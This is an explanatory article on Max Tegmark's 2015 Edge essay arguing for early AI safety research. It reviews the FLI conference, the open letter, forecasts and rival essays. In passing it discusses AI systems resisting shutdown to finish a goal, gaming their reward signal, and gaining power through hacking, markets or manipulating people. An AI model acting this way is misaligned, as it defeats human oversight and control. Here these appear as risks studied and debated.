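# Max Tegmark's "Let's Get Prepared!" (2015): the case for AI safety research before superhuman AI

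## What is "Let's Get Prepared!", and what prompted it?

*Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) is an essay of fewer than 800 words by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on how people should respond to the prospect of machines that think. Tegmark asks researchers in many fields to start work now on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) beneficial, before machines outdo people at all intellectual tasks. He also dismisses eight common views as red herrings and warns against "running unprepared toward the biggest event in human history". He wrote the essay in January 2015 as president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that had just held a conference and published an open letter on the same subject.

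### The Edge question of 2015

The essay answers a question from Edge, a website that the literary agent John Brockman founded in 1996 as an online salon for scientists, writers and artists. According to Long Now's *Edge Question 02015* (2015), Brockman started each year from 1998 by asking Edge's members one question, which they answered in short essays. The question for 2015 was "What do you think about machines that think?"

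In his prompt for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman wrote that the philosophers' debate of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think had given way to a debate over how to deal with AI that many people believed had arrived. He credited the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea of "superintelligence" and the astronomer Martin Rees with the phrase "Our Final Hour". He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had recently made headlines by saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He told contributors to grow up and wrote, "Enough already with the science fiction and the movies". He also asked whether thinking machines would expect civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for people.

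Edge published 186 responses, about 131,500 words in all, and Tegmark's is roughly average in length. Brockman later gathered the answers in a 576-page book, *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015), which went on sale on 6 October. The contributors wrote without seeing one another's work, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro mentioned when he posted his own answer in *Edge Essay* (2015). So Tegmark was not replying to his fellow contributors when he dismissed eight views that he says he found in the "blogosphere", although several of them held such views.

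Tegmark sidesteps the question as Brockman put it. He says in his first sentence that he is interested in what people do about AI, then turns to what his own institute was doing.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. His co-founders were Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme. Tegmark sat on the eleven-member scientific organising committee with the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, research directors from Google and Microsoft, and academics such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer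 scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Tallinn had also co-founded, provided money and organisational help.

Four themes each got an overview talk and a session of about three hours:

- how to get the economic gains from AI while limiting harm to the labour market;
- how and when anyone might create human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people at all or nearly all cognitive tasks;
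- whether an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems design ever better AI systems, was "science or fiction";
- how law and ethics should treat autonomous systems such as self-driving cars and weapons.

Tegmark's essay follows this programme closely. The three "classic questions" near its beginning match the first three sessions almost exactly: what will happen to jobs, when machines will outcompete people, and what will happen afterwards.

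To encourage candour, FLI invited no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, which it took to mean that nobody's talks or statements would circulate without their permission. Tegmark cites the attendees twice in the essay, once for their forecast of human-level AI and once for their laughter at the idea that people worried about AI do not understand computers, and outsiders could check neither claim. About 70 researchers attended, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and even after the event the organisers would not give the magazine a complete list. FLI's page now names most of them under a group photograph.

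### The open letter

FLI put the open letter online on 11 January. It appears in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and is four paragraphs long and rather dry. The signatories begin with AI's recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and driving. They describe a "virtuous cycle" in which, once such a technology leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, so investment in research grows. They therefore expect AI to affect society more and more, and say it might even help to end disease and poverty. Because so much is at stake, they recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and sum up the goal as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

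The signatories' strongest warning in the letter is the phrase "potential pitfalls", and they do not say there what the pitfalls are. They do not predict a catastrophe, mention superhuman AI, or ask anyone to slow down or any government to regulate. The closest they come to the distant future is mentioning a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

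The letter was so mild that it was easy to sign. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on the first day, and FLI's page now shows 11,251 signatures. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superhuman AI, signed. So did Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in neural networks, as well as the founders of DeepMind, Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Their names are good evidence that the field's leaders thought such research worthwhile in 2015, but no evidence that the signatories agreed on how large the danger was or how soon it might come.

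Tegmark, whom FLI's page lists as the contact for the letter, reused much of its language in his essay, including "robust and beneficial" and the advice to reap the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. But he goes well beyond what the signatories had agreed to. He calls the arrival of thinking machines "the most important event in human history", and perhaps the worst.

### The research priorities paper

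The detail was in a document attached to the letter. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted it, according to Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015). The version now in circulation, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is a slightly later text that *AI Magazine* printed in its last issue of 2015. The changes seem to be small. One concerns responsibility for autonomous weapons. In the January draft, as quoted in CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, the question was how this responsibility should "be distributed", while in the later version it is how responsibility can stay with specific people.

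Most of the short-term priorities are unrelated to superhuman machines. In economics, Russell and colleagues want forecasts of which jobs automation will replace and in what order, and they ask which policies would help the people who lose them. In law, they ask who is liable when an autonomous car crashes. They note that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

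The proposed computer science research covers four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its specification does not behave in unwanted ways. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system, and control means keeping the ability to correct it after it starts running.

Validity is the least obvious of these. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is flawless, the system can fail because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong ψ with an example from Russell's textbook, in which an engineer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because the robot can also empty its dirt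 container, it will dump and clean up the same dirt for ever. The robot meets its specification, but the engineer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof could have exposed this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" against which to test ψ.

The long-term priorities take the same four problems and apply them to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

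- On verification, the difficulty is a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times. Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, in which such a system would prove that its equally powerful successor reasons correctly.
- On validity, nobody can write out human values in full. A capable system that learns from rewards might also seize control of the reward signal, much as the vacuum cleaner exploits its dirt count. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system works out what people want by watching what they do.
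- On security, Russell and colleagues suggest research on "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust.
- On control, they point out that a system with a task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. They call systems without this tendency "corrigible" and think that work on them is feasible.

Russell and colleagues discuss the intelligence explosion last, quoting both the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about it and the panel's wish for more research. Without claiming that human-level AI is likely, they argue that a non-negligible probability of it justifies a modest research budget, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also object to critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI".

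### When Tegmark wrote the essay

The dates on FLI's website can be misleading. Its page for the letter shows 28 October 2015, and its main page on the conference shows 12 October, months after both events. The letter was public by 11 January, the date of both CSER's notice, which reproduces the text, and FLI's own announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015).

Tegmark remarks that the media had misdescribed the letter "within a day", so he cannot have finished the essay before about 12 January. He had probably finished it by 16 January, when the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published the first newspaper selection of answers in Edge's list of its press coverage (2015). This later date is less certain because the newspaper did not print Tegmark's essay, and Edge could have added it to the website after the others. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, noted that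 Musk announced a $10 million gift on 15 January for research along the lines of the letter, with FLI to administer the grants. Tegmark's essay discusses what his institute was doing but does not mention the gift, which is slight evidence that he finished before the announcement.

### What the press made of the letter

The first distraction Tegmark lists is scaremongering. He complains that the media described the letter as "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising", and that many journalists seem unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot.

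Some of the coverage fits the charge. Statt (2015) opened his article for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. Gizmodo's *How AI Could Ruin Humanity, According to Smart Humans*, which appeared about 24 hours after the letter, described the proposal as an attempt to avoid building "mechanized Horsemen of the Apocalypse". It then listed five predictions of doom, none of them from the letter.

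Other outlets covered the letter soberly. The news agency AFP, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), quoted its hopes about disease and poverty and listed its research questions on weapons, cars and loss of control. One copy of the story carries a photograph of Roboy, an unarmed humanoid robot from the University of Zurich. CIO went through verification, validity, security and control. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) joked about enslavement under its headline, but called the letter "considerably more upbeat" than the warnings Hawking and Musk had given elsewhere.

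More often the headline was at fault. The BBC News report is a fair summary, but its headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, is false, because the signatories made no such pledge. Live Science's report, headlined *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*, has the same fault. Neither phrase that Tegmark puts in quotation marks appears in the AFP, BBC, CIO, Gizmodo, Live Science or Register reports. He may have been paraphrasing or thinking of other outlets. His complaint holds for many of the headlines and a smaller share of the articles.

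A journalist had made the same complaint at greater length in Popular Science, accusing CNET and the BBC of fear-mongering and of not interviewing anyone who had worked on the letter. Popular Science did interview people who had worked on it. Krakovna was alarmed at the coverage, and Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped to organise the conference, said that a takeover by superintelligent machines was "not that big of a worry for us". But in Tegmark's essay, that possibility is the main reason to prepare. Reporters also had reason to bring up Hawking and Musk, since both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and Musk had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion. After Musk announced his gift, Popular Science added an update conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence.

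## What does the essay argue, and how well do its replies hold up?

Tegmark never sets out his argument step by step, and he spends more than a third of the essay on other people's mistakes. The steps, in order, are:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
2. It may arrive within the lifetime of people now living.
3. Its arrival will be the most important event in human history, and could turn out to be the best or the worst.
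4. Which of these it is will depend on how people prepare.
5. Preparing means solving very difficult research problems, which need experts on society as well as on AI.
6. The research should therefore start now.

Tegmark had made much the same case in May 2014, in an article for *The Independent* with Hawking, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. In a passage that appears in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), they imagine that a superior alien civilisation sends word that it will arrive in a few decades, and people answer, "OK, call us when you get here". Tegmark's essay claims only that superhuman AI may come, which is easier to defend than the analogy's implication that it certainly will.

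Tegmark gives no reason for the third step. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives one, which it credits to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all such work could set off an intelligence explosion.

The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Tegmark writes that because the problems are hard, "we need to start working on them now". But a hard problem is worth starting early only if early work makes progress on it, which Tegmark takes for granted. Scott Alexander listed this as one of five premises in a similar argument on his blog Slate Star Codex: "It is possible to do useful research now".

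### The comparison with fire

Tegmark's main historical example is fire. He writes that after people learned to make it, they developed fire extinguishers and fire safety codes. He thinks it is just as natural to study AI's effects on society now that success in AI is in sight.

Fire is a poor example of preparing in advance, because people learned fire safety from disasters. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, a short history of the subject, lists great city fires from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923. Builders learned that exits must be able to empty a whole building and that doors should open outwards only after deadly fires at the Iroquois Theatre in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in 1911. Electric lighting did away with open flames but at first made fires more likely, and insurers had to set up an organisation to test electrical products.

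Tegmark says that managing the effects becomes "progressively more important" with more powerful technologies, such as nuclear energy, synthetic biology and AI. That is a reason to take more care, but he does not explain why the care must come first. He did so in an October 2017 op-ed for NHPR, *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, where fire became an example of the approach to avoid. Learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, he wrote, but it is "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, where "even a single mistake is unacceptable". He compared AI safety research with the work of the Apollo programme's leaders, who thought through what could go wrong before they sent anyone to the moon.

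Tallinn (2015), in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, his own answer to the Edge question, describes a better precedent, a report called LA-602. Scientists on the Manhattan Project prepared it six months before the first nuclear test to find out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could base their calculations on a bomb they had designed, though, while AI safety researchers in 2015 had no design for a superhuman machine.

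The historian of fire safety at The Roots of Progress expects AI to become safe the way buildings did, gradually and through many partial measures, though he grants that some disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from. Whether he or Tegmark is right depends on how AI systems fail. Fire is a good model if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, because people can then learn from small accidents. But if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, there will be no small accidents to learn from.

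### The case for starting early

The following example, which is not Tegmark's and uses invented numbers, illustrates the timing argument. Suppose that safety research will take 30 years, and that the chance of human-level AI is 10% by 2045 and 20% by 2055. Research that starts in 2015 has a 10% chance of being late, and waiting until 2025 doubles that risk. In general, if F(t) is the probability that human-level AI exists by year t, research that starts in year s and takes R years will be late with probability F(s + R).

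So the argument depends much more on the chance of an early arrival than on the most likely date. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 can accept the argument, as long as they allow a 10% chance of 2045. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reasons in the same way. In its *AI FAQ* (2015), FLI says that making superintelligent systems robust "will likely take decades", though it does not say how it arrived at that estimate. Elsewhere, it warns against leaving the work until "the night before some programmers drinking Red Bull decide to switch one on".

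The home-insurance argument in the research priorities paper has a similar shape: the chance of disaster need not be high to justify a modest cost. Spending on safety is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L the loss, r the share of the expected loss that the spending removes, and C the cost. A homeowner knows r before signing, because the policy states what the insurer will pay. Russell and colleagues argue that p is more than negligible, and few people would dispute that L is enormous. What they leave unproved is r, namely that early research would help. They offer only their judgement that some of the work looks feasible. If r is zero, no values of p and L can justify the cost.

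FLI comes close to admitting this in its FAQ, which recommends starting long-term work now if only to learn "how much early progress is actually possible". This is the most defensible form of the argument, because a small programme would teach people something useful even if it found the work to be premature.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered when to do work on reducing existential risk in general, and found that the best time depends on the kind of work. Some work is more useful later, when researchers can see the danger more clearly, but choosing a direction and building up a field are more useful early, and he recommended these for the decade ahead. Tegmark's conference and open letter fit that recommendation better than most of the technical problems in the research priorities paper do.

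### The eight objections

Tegmark complains about scaremongering by journalists, and the coverage of the open letter partly supports him. But this complaint doesn't answer readers who doubt that superhuman AI is dangerous.

Tegmark, a physicist, rejects the view that superhuman AI is impossible. He argues that his own brain is a computer made of ordinary particles, quarks and electrons, and that no law of physics prevents people from building a more intelligent one. Some people did hold the view he rejects. In a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference, reprinted by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 50 of 123 people answered that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Tegmark's reply works against anyone who agrees that thinking is something a physical brain does, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI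 will arrive soon. No law of physics forbids fusion power plants either, and FLI lists them among the promised technologies that have not arrived.

Rich Sutton went a little further in his Puerto Rico overview talk, *Creating Human-level AI*. He argued that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually work out how they function and then improve on them with materials that evolution never had. He put the chance of this ever happening at about 90%.

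Tegmark answers the objection "It won't happen in our lifetime" by saying that nobody knows the probability, but that most of the AI researchers at the conference put it above 50%. The uncertainty alone is enough of an answer, since the objector claims to know. Russell and colleagues support this point with the case of Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. FLI also gives an example of the opposite mistake. In the 1950s the founders of AI expected ten men to make significant progress in two months on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Because experts have been wrong in both directions, there is good reason not to rule out an early date, but their record doesn't help us predict when it will happen.

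Tegmark next answers the claim that "Machines can't control humans". He replies that people control tigers because they are smarter, so if people cease to be the smartest on the planet, they "might also cede control". The comparison is enough to refute "can't", but it is a loose guide to what is likely, because tigers did not build people, choose their aims or keep an off switch. Intelligence alone is also of little use to an unarmed person in a tiger's cage. People get their power over tigers from weapons and organisation, which took many generations to develop. In its FAQ, FLI suggests that a machine could turn intelligence into power through an internet connection, by making money on financial markets, hacking computers, and manipulating or paying people.

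In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, an interview from later in 2015, Tegmark raised a danger that the essay omits. The owner of the first superhuman AI could gain huge power over everyone else "without anyone voting for" them, even if the machine stayed under control.

Tegmark responds to the objection "Machines don't have goals" by saying that many AI systems do, because people program them that way. FLI gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which has the goal of hitting its target. The reply is right if a goal is simply a result that a system's behaviour steers towards, which doesn't require consciousness. But a missile's goal is narrow and ends with its flight, while Tegmark worries about systems with broad and lasting goals. The missile example does not show that human-level AI will have goals of that kind.

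Tegmark agrees with the sixth objection, that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent, "but its goals may one day clash with yours". He gives the example that people don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, "too bad for the ants". The example shows that a powerful agent can do great harm without malice, but the goals in it clash from the start. Tegmark never shows why an AI's goals would clash with people's by default, given that people, unlike the ants, will design the more powerful agent.

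He and his colleagues argued for this elsewhere, starting from how hard it is to say what one wants. Tegmark's example in Scientific American is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. In FLI's FAQ, someone who has to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco no matter what closes the bridges every morning. The more effectively a system pursues an incomplete goal, the more harm it can do to the things its designers forgot to include. Russell and colleagues add that many different goals give a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, such as information, freedom of action and safety from disruption. They are cautious about this idea, attributing it to others and asking for research on when it holds. The anthill would be a fair illustration of this argument, but the essay leaves the argument out, so Tegmark assumes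 the clash he needed to prove.

In reply to "Humans deserve to be replaced", Tegmark suggests asking any parent how they would feel about someone replacing their child with a machine, "and whether they'd like a say in the decision". The first question appeals to feeling, and a believer in replacement could answer that parents are bound to be biased. The second question is much better, because even if machines would be worthier successors, it does not follow that a few engineers may decide for everyone else.

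Sutton ended his talk at the conference with a milder version of this view. He said that "conventional humans will be less important", and that they should lose their "sense of entitlement" and share power with AIs. He warned that super-intelligent slaves would be super-intelligent adversaries. He did not say that people deserve to be replaced, but the parent's feelings are not a sufficient answer to his position.

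The last objection is that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work. Tegmark reports that when someone mentioned this claim at the conference, "the assembled AI researchers laughed hard". According to FLI, the speaker was Russell, which explains the laughter, since he co-wrote the standard AI textbook. But the laughter doesn't refute the objection, especially since the audience had come to discuss the risks of AI. The open letter is better evidence, because people who plainly understood computers signed it. CSER named among the first signatories Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author and a research director at Google.

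The list omits the objection that it was too early for useful work, although this objection bears most directly on Tegmark's conclusion. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng made the point in a well-known remark comparing fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. FLI says that Ng does care about safety, but gives more weight to short-term problems because he expects human-level AI later. Someone with his view could accept all eight of Tegmark's replies and still see no need to hurry.

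### The forecast from Puerto Rico

The only figure in the essay is that most AI researchers at the conference put the odds of human-level AI "during our lifetime" above 50%. FLI has published other versions of this figure. In its FAQ, the odds are above 50% "for this century", with many researchers expecting it much sooner. In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, most of them guessed it would happen before 2060. Further down the same page, FLI reports that the median answer in a poll at the conference put the date for 50% odds at 2045, and notes that some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

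These statements can all be true. If half of the researchers gave 2045 or earlier, a larger share would have given 2060 or earlier, and a still larger share 2100 or earlier. But the statements give different impressions. In January 2015, "this century" meant the next 85 years, longer than any adult at the conference could expect to live. "Our lifetime" might mean 30 years to one reader and 60 to another. FLI does not give the question's wording on either page, or say how many people answered it or who counted as an AI researcher.

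The attendees were also a weak sample, because FLI had chosen them. The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include a hedge-fund partner and a moral psychologist, whom Tegmark presumably left out of his count. They also include staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who studied the dangers of superhuman AI, and founders of DeepMind, who were trying to build general AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) explains why such groups tend to give early dates. People who expect quick success are more likely to join a project, and once they join, they are optimistic about their own work. People who think the effects of human-level AI are worth discussing now are also more likely to attend a conference about them. But people who work on general AI probably know the most about it, so it is hard to remove the bias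 without losing some of the expertise.

In his slides, Sutton gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance that it would never arrive. He called the chance of it arriving "within all of our expected lifetimes" significant.

The best-known poll at the time was the one that Müller and Bostrom had carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person does. This is an easier target than Tegmark's, which is human-level ability on all cognitive tasks. The median answers were:

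| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
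| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on replies from people at the 2012 conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise or host. These attendees supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and every other group's median date was eight to ten years later. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, prefers the most-cited authors as a sample, and their median was 2050.

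The poll also had a low response rate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not respond held different views. They presented the poll as a measure of opinion, to be taken with "some grains of salt", and noted that forecasts of AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. Their own median was about 27 years ahead, and the Puerto Rico median was 30.

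The poll gives some support to Tegmark's claim that the outcome could be very good or very bad. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and an 18% chance that it would be an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave lower figures, 20% and 8%.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed a broader group and received replies from 352 of 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It asked about a harder target, with machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to AI Impacts, the median date for a 50% chance of this was 2056 or later when the question was about tasks, and 2106 or later when it was about occupations. If a change of wording can move the answer by 50 years, a figure from a conference that didn't publish its wording deserves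 little weight.

Tegmark's argument depends on the chance that advanced AI arrives early. The most-cited researchers in the Müller and Bostrom poll gave estimates of this almost as early as the enthusiasts did. Their median date for a 10% chance was 2024, only nine years after he wrote the essay.

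## How did other Edge respondents answer the same question?

The Edge contributors wrote independently and disagree about whether and when anyone can build superhuman AI, whether it would be dangerous, and what to do about it.

Computer experts disagreed about whether AI was dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) is a selection of 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers, four of whom were the institute's own advisers or staff. In it, Roger Schank, a veteran AI researcher, wrote that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of", while Russell warned that capable machines with the wrong values could cause "species-ending problems".

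### Can anyone build it, and when?

A few contributors doubted that a machine could ever think as people do. Arikha (2015), a research associate at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris, argued that human thought depends on a body with hormones and emotions, and did not believe that anyone could reproduce one. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made a similar argument by comparing happiness to the state of being fried, as french fries are. He said that both are physical states and that computers produce only information, so they can produce neither. Without feeling, he argued, there is no mind. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future, and added that if he was wrong, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant.

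Gelernter's argument does not address Tegmark's concern that machines will outdo people at intellectual tasks, because a machine could do that without feeling anything. Gelernter grants that computers can imitate important parts of thinking and make other machines act on the physical world.

Other contributors accept that thinking machines are possible but think they are far off. The physicist Carlo Rovelli compares the gap between the best computers and a child's brain to that between a drop of water and the Pacific Ocean. He calls any discussion of how to deal with thinking machines "totally premature", an objection that Tegmark's list does not include.

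Lawrence Krauss, also a physicist, tried to calculate the delay. He estimates that a computer of the current type with the brain's storage and processing capacity would use more than 10 terawatts, while a brain uses about 10 watts. The ratio is 10¹², or about 40 doublings. Since computing per watt had been doubling roughly every three years, computers would need about 120 years to become as efficient as brains. But a machine can be dangerous without being that efficient. If it could draw 10 megawatts, about what a large supercomputer uses, 20 doublings would be enough, which would take about 60 years at the same rate.

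In *Yes, But*, Gershenfeld (2015) expects AI to follow the usual course of a disruptive technology. Its exponential growth looks like a sudden revolution, then runs into limits and levels off, and "the extreme hopes and fears disappear". But he does not explain why AI should level off before it surpasses people, and he still thinks it prudent to ask whether AI is dangerous.

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were trying to build general AI, but they rejected some people's view that human-level AI was just around the corner. They expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers", and thought the delay would give people time to work on safety and ethics. Rovelli, by contrast, sees a distant date as a reason not to start preparing yet.

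Aguirre's answer shows that the case for preparing does not depend on Tegmark's forecast. Aguirre co-founded FLI with Tegmark but gave general-purpose AI only about a 1% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance within thirty. Human intelligence evolved over millions of generations, and he suspects that reproducing it will take almost as much computation as evolution did, far more than anyone will have for many decades. He got his figures by multiplying the chance that this analysis was wrong by the kind of probability AI experts give. For example, a 20% chance of being wrong and an expert estimate of 50% would give 10%.

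But if such a machine did arrive, Aguirre thought it would probably be "insane". Its makers would have built it from parts that barely worked together, whereas evolution had tested human minds for aeons. He was frustrated by people who don't worry about one outcome because they expect another. When the future of humanity is at stake, he wrote, even 99% confidence is not enough. Physicists would never have built the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, if there had been a 1% chance that it would make black holes that consumed the world. They had extremely strong arguments that it would not, and Aguirre wanted equally strong arguments about AI, though he did not want to stop its development.

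Dylan Evans, who runs a company called Projection Point, distrusted this kind of reasoning and compared it to a thought experiment called "Pascal's mugging". A mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. However little Pascal believes him, the promised sum eventually becomes so large that the expected gain exceeds the loss, and anyone who simply multiplies probabilities by payoffs must hand over the wallet. Evans argues that the same reasoning lets a tiny chance of saving billions of imaginary future people justify any spending on AI safety. He adds that the people who make this argument often earn their living from it.

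Evans's objection does not work against Aguirre's 10%, because 10% is not a tiny chance. The objection is stronger if early research has only a tiny chance of helping, because with the whole human future at stake, the research would seem worth doing even then.

### Would it be dangerous?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a detailed case against worrying. He starts, as Tegmark does, from the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind. He doubts that anyone will build one, because it would not pay. The inventors of the car did not have to duplicate the horse, and a machine that drives a car does not need the rest of a person's abilities. He calls fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy". For him they are closer to the Y2K bug, the worry that computers which stored years as two digits would fail in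 2000, than to the Manhattan Project. He gives four reasons:

- Progress is slow. Human-level AI is "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always has been. Experts have wrongly dismissed some advances, but they have also promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities.
- Engineers build in safeguards. They need no new moral philosophy for this, only the common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. An AI could trample on human safety in pursuit of some other goal only if it arrived faster than engineers could design precautions.
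- Goals are separate from intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and people who expect robots to seize power are projecting the psychology of alpha males onto them.
- Deliberate misuse would be difficult. An evil genius would have to recruit perfectly loyal and competent accomplices and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro agreed with Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence, but drew the opposite conclusion, that nobody can count on an intelligent machine to be ethical. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a scientist and investor, was more hopeful. He thought destructive behaviour would be unintelligent, since it is hard to reverse and so reduces a machine's future options.

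Omohundro's main point is that many different goals give a system reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. He calls these subgoals "rational drives" and expects them in most systems, though the research priorities paper treats the idea more cautiously. Suppose a system's only goal is to prove theorems, and it has a 90% chance of proving the next one if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. If it chooses whatever makes a proof most likely, it will choose to stay on. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist, wrote that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off", and he may be right, but Omohundro's argument does not require them to mind.

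Pinker therefore gives a good reason to think that a machine would not want power for its own sake, but doesn't rule out that it would seek power as a means to another goal. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that choose their actions to serve a goal and know enough to see that people might switch them off. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby pointed out that existing AI systems had at most trivial motives and no comprehensive picture of the world, and thought it would be "insane" to turn them into motivated agents. Omohundro, though, expected military and economic arms races to push developers into deploying autonomous systems too early.

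Russell thinks the danger comes from how AI researchers work. They give a machine a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and try to make it better at getting a high score. But Russell writes that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". A machine that only maximises the number of paper clips might turn all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Researchers would then say that the machine had decided well and the utility function was wrong, but Russell says nobody would accept that excuse from a person.

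Russell's remedy is inverse reinforcement learning, which the research priorities paper also suggests. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee would learn that the owner values coffee, without wanting any itself. Russell does not think this will be easy, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ. But he is optimistic, partly because people have left a huge record of what they do and what they think of it. Makers of domestic robots and self-driving cars also have a commercial reason to solve the problem. And a machine that is averse to risk and unsure what people want should consult them before doing anything serious.

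Russell and Pinker both expect ordinary engineering to provide some of the safety. But Pinker thinks engineers already know what to do, while Russell thinks his field has neglected half of the problem. Pinker's comparison with table saws does not settle this, because a table saw cannot learn to get around its guard and an AI might. His comparison with Y2K is not entirely reassuring either, because programmers spent years correcting dates before 2000 and people still argue about how much trouble they prevented.

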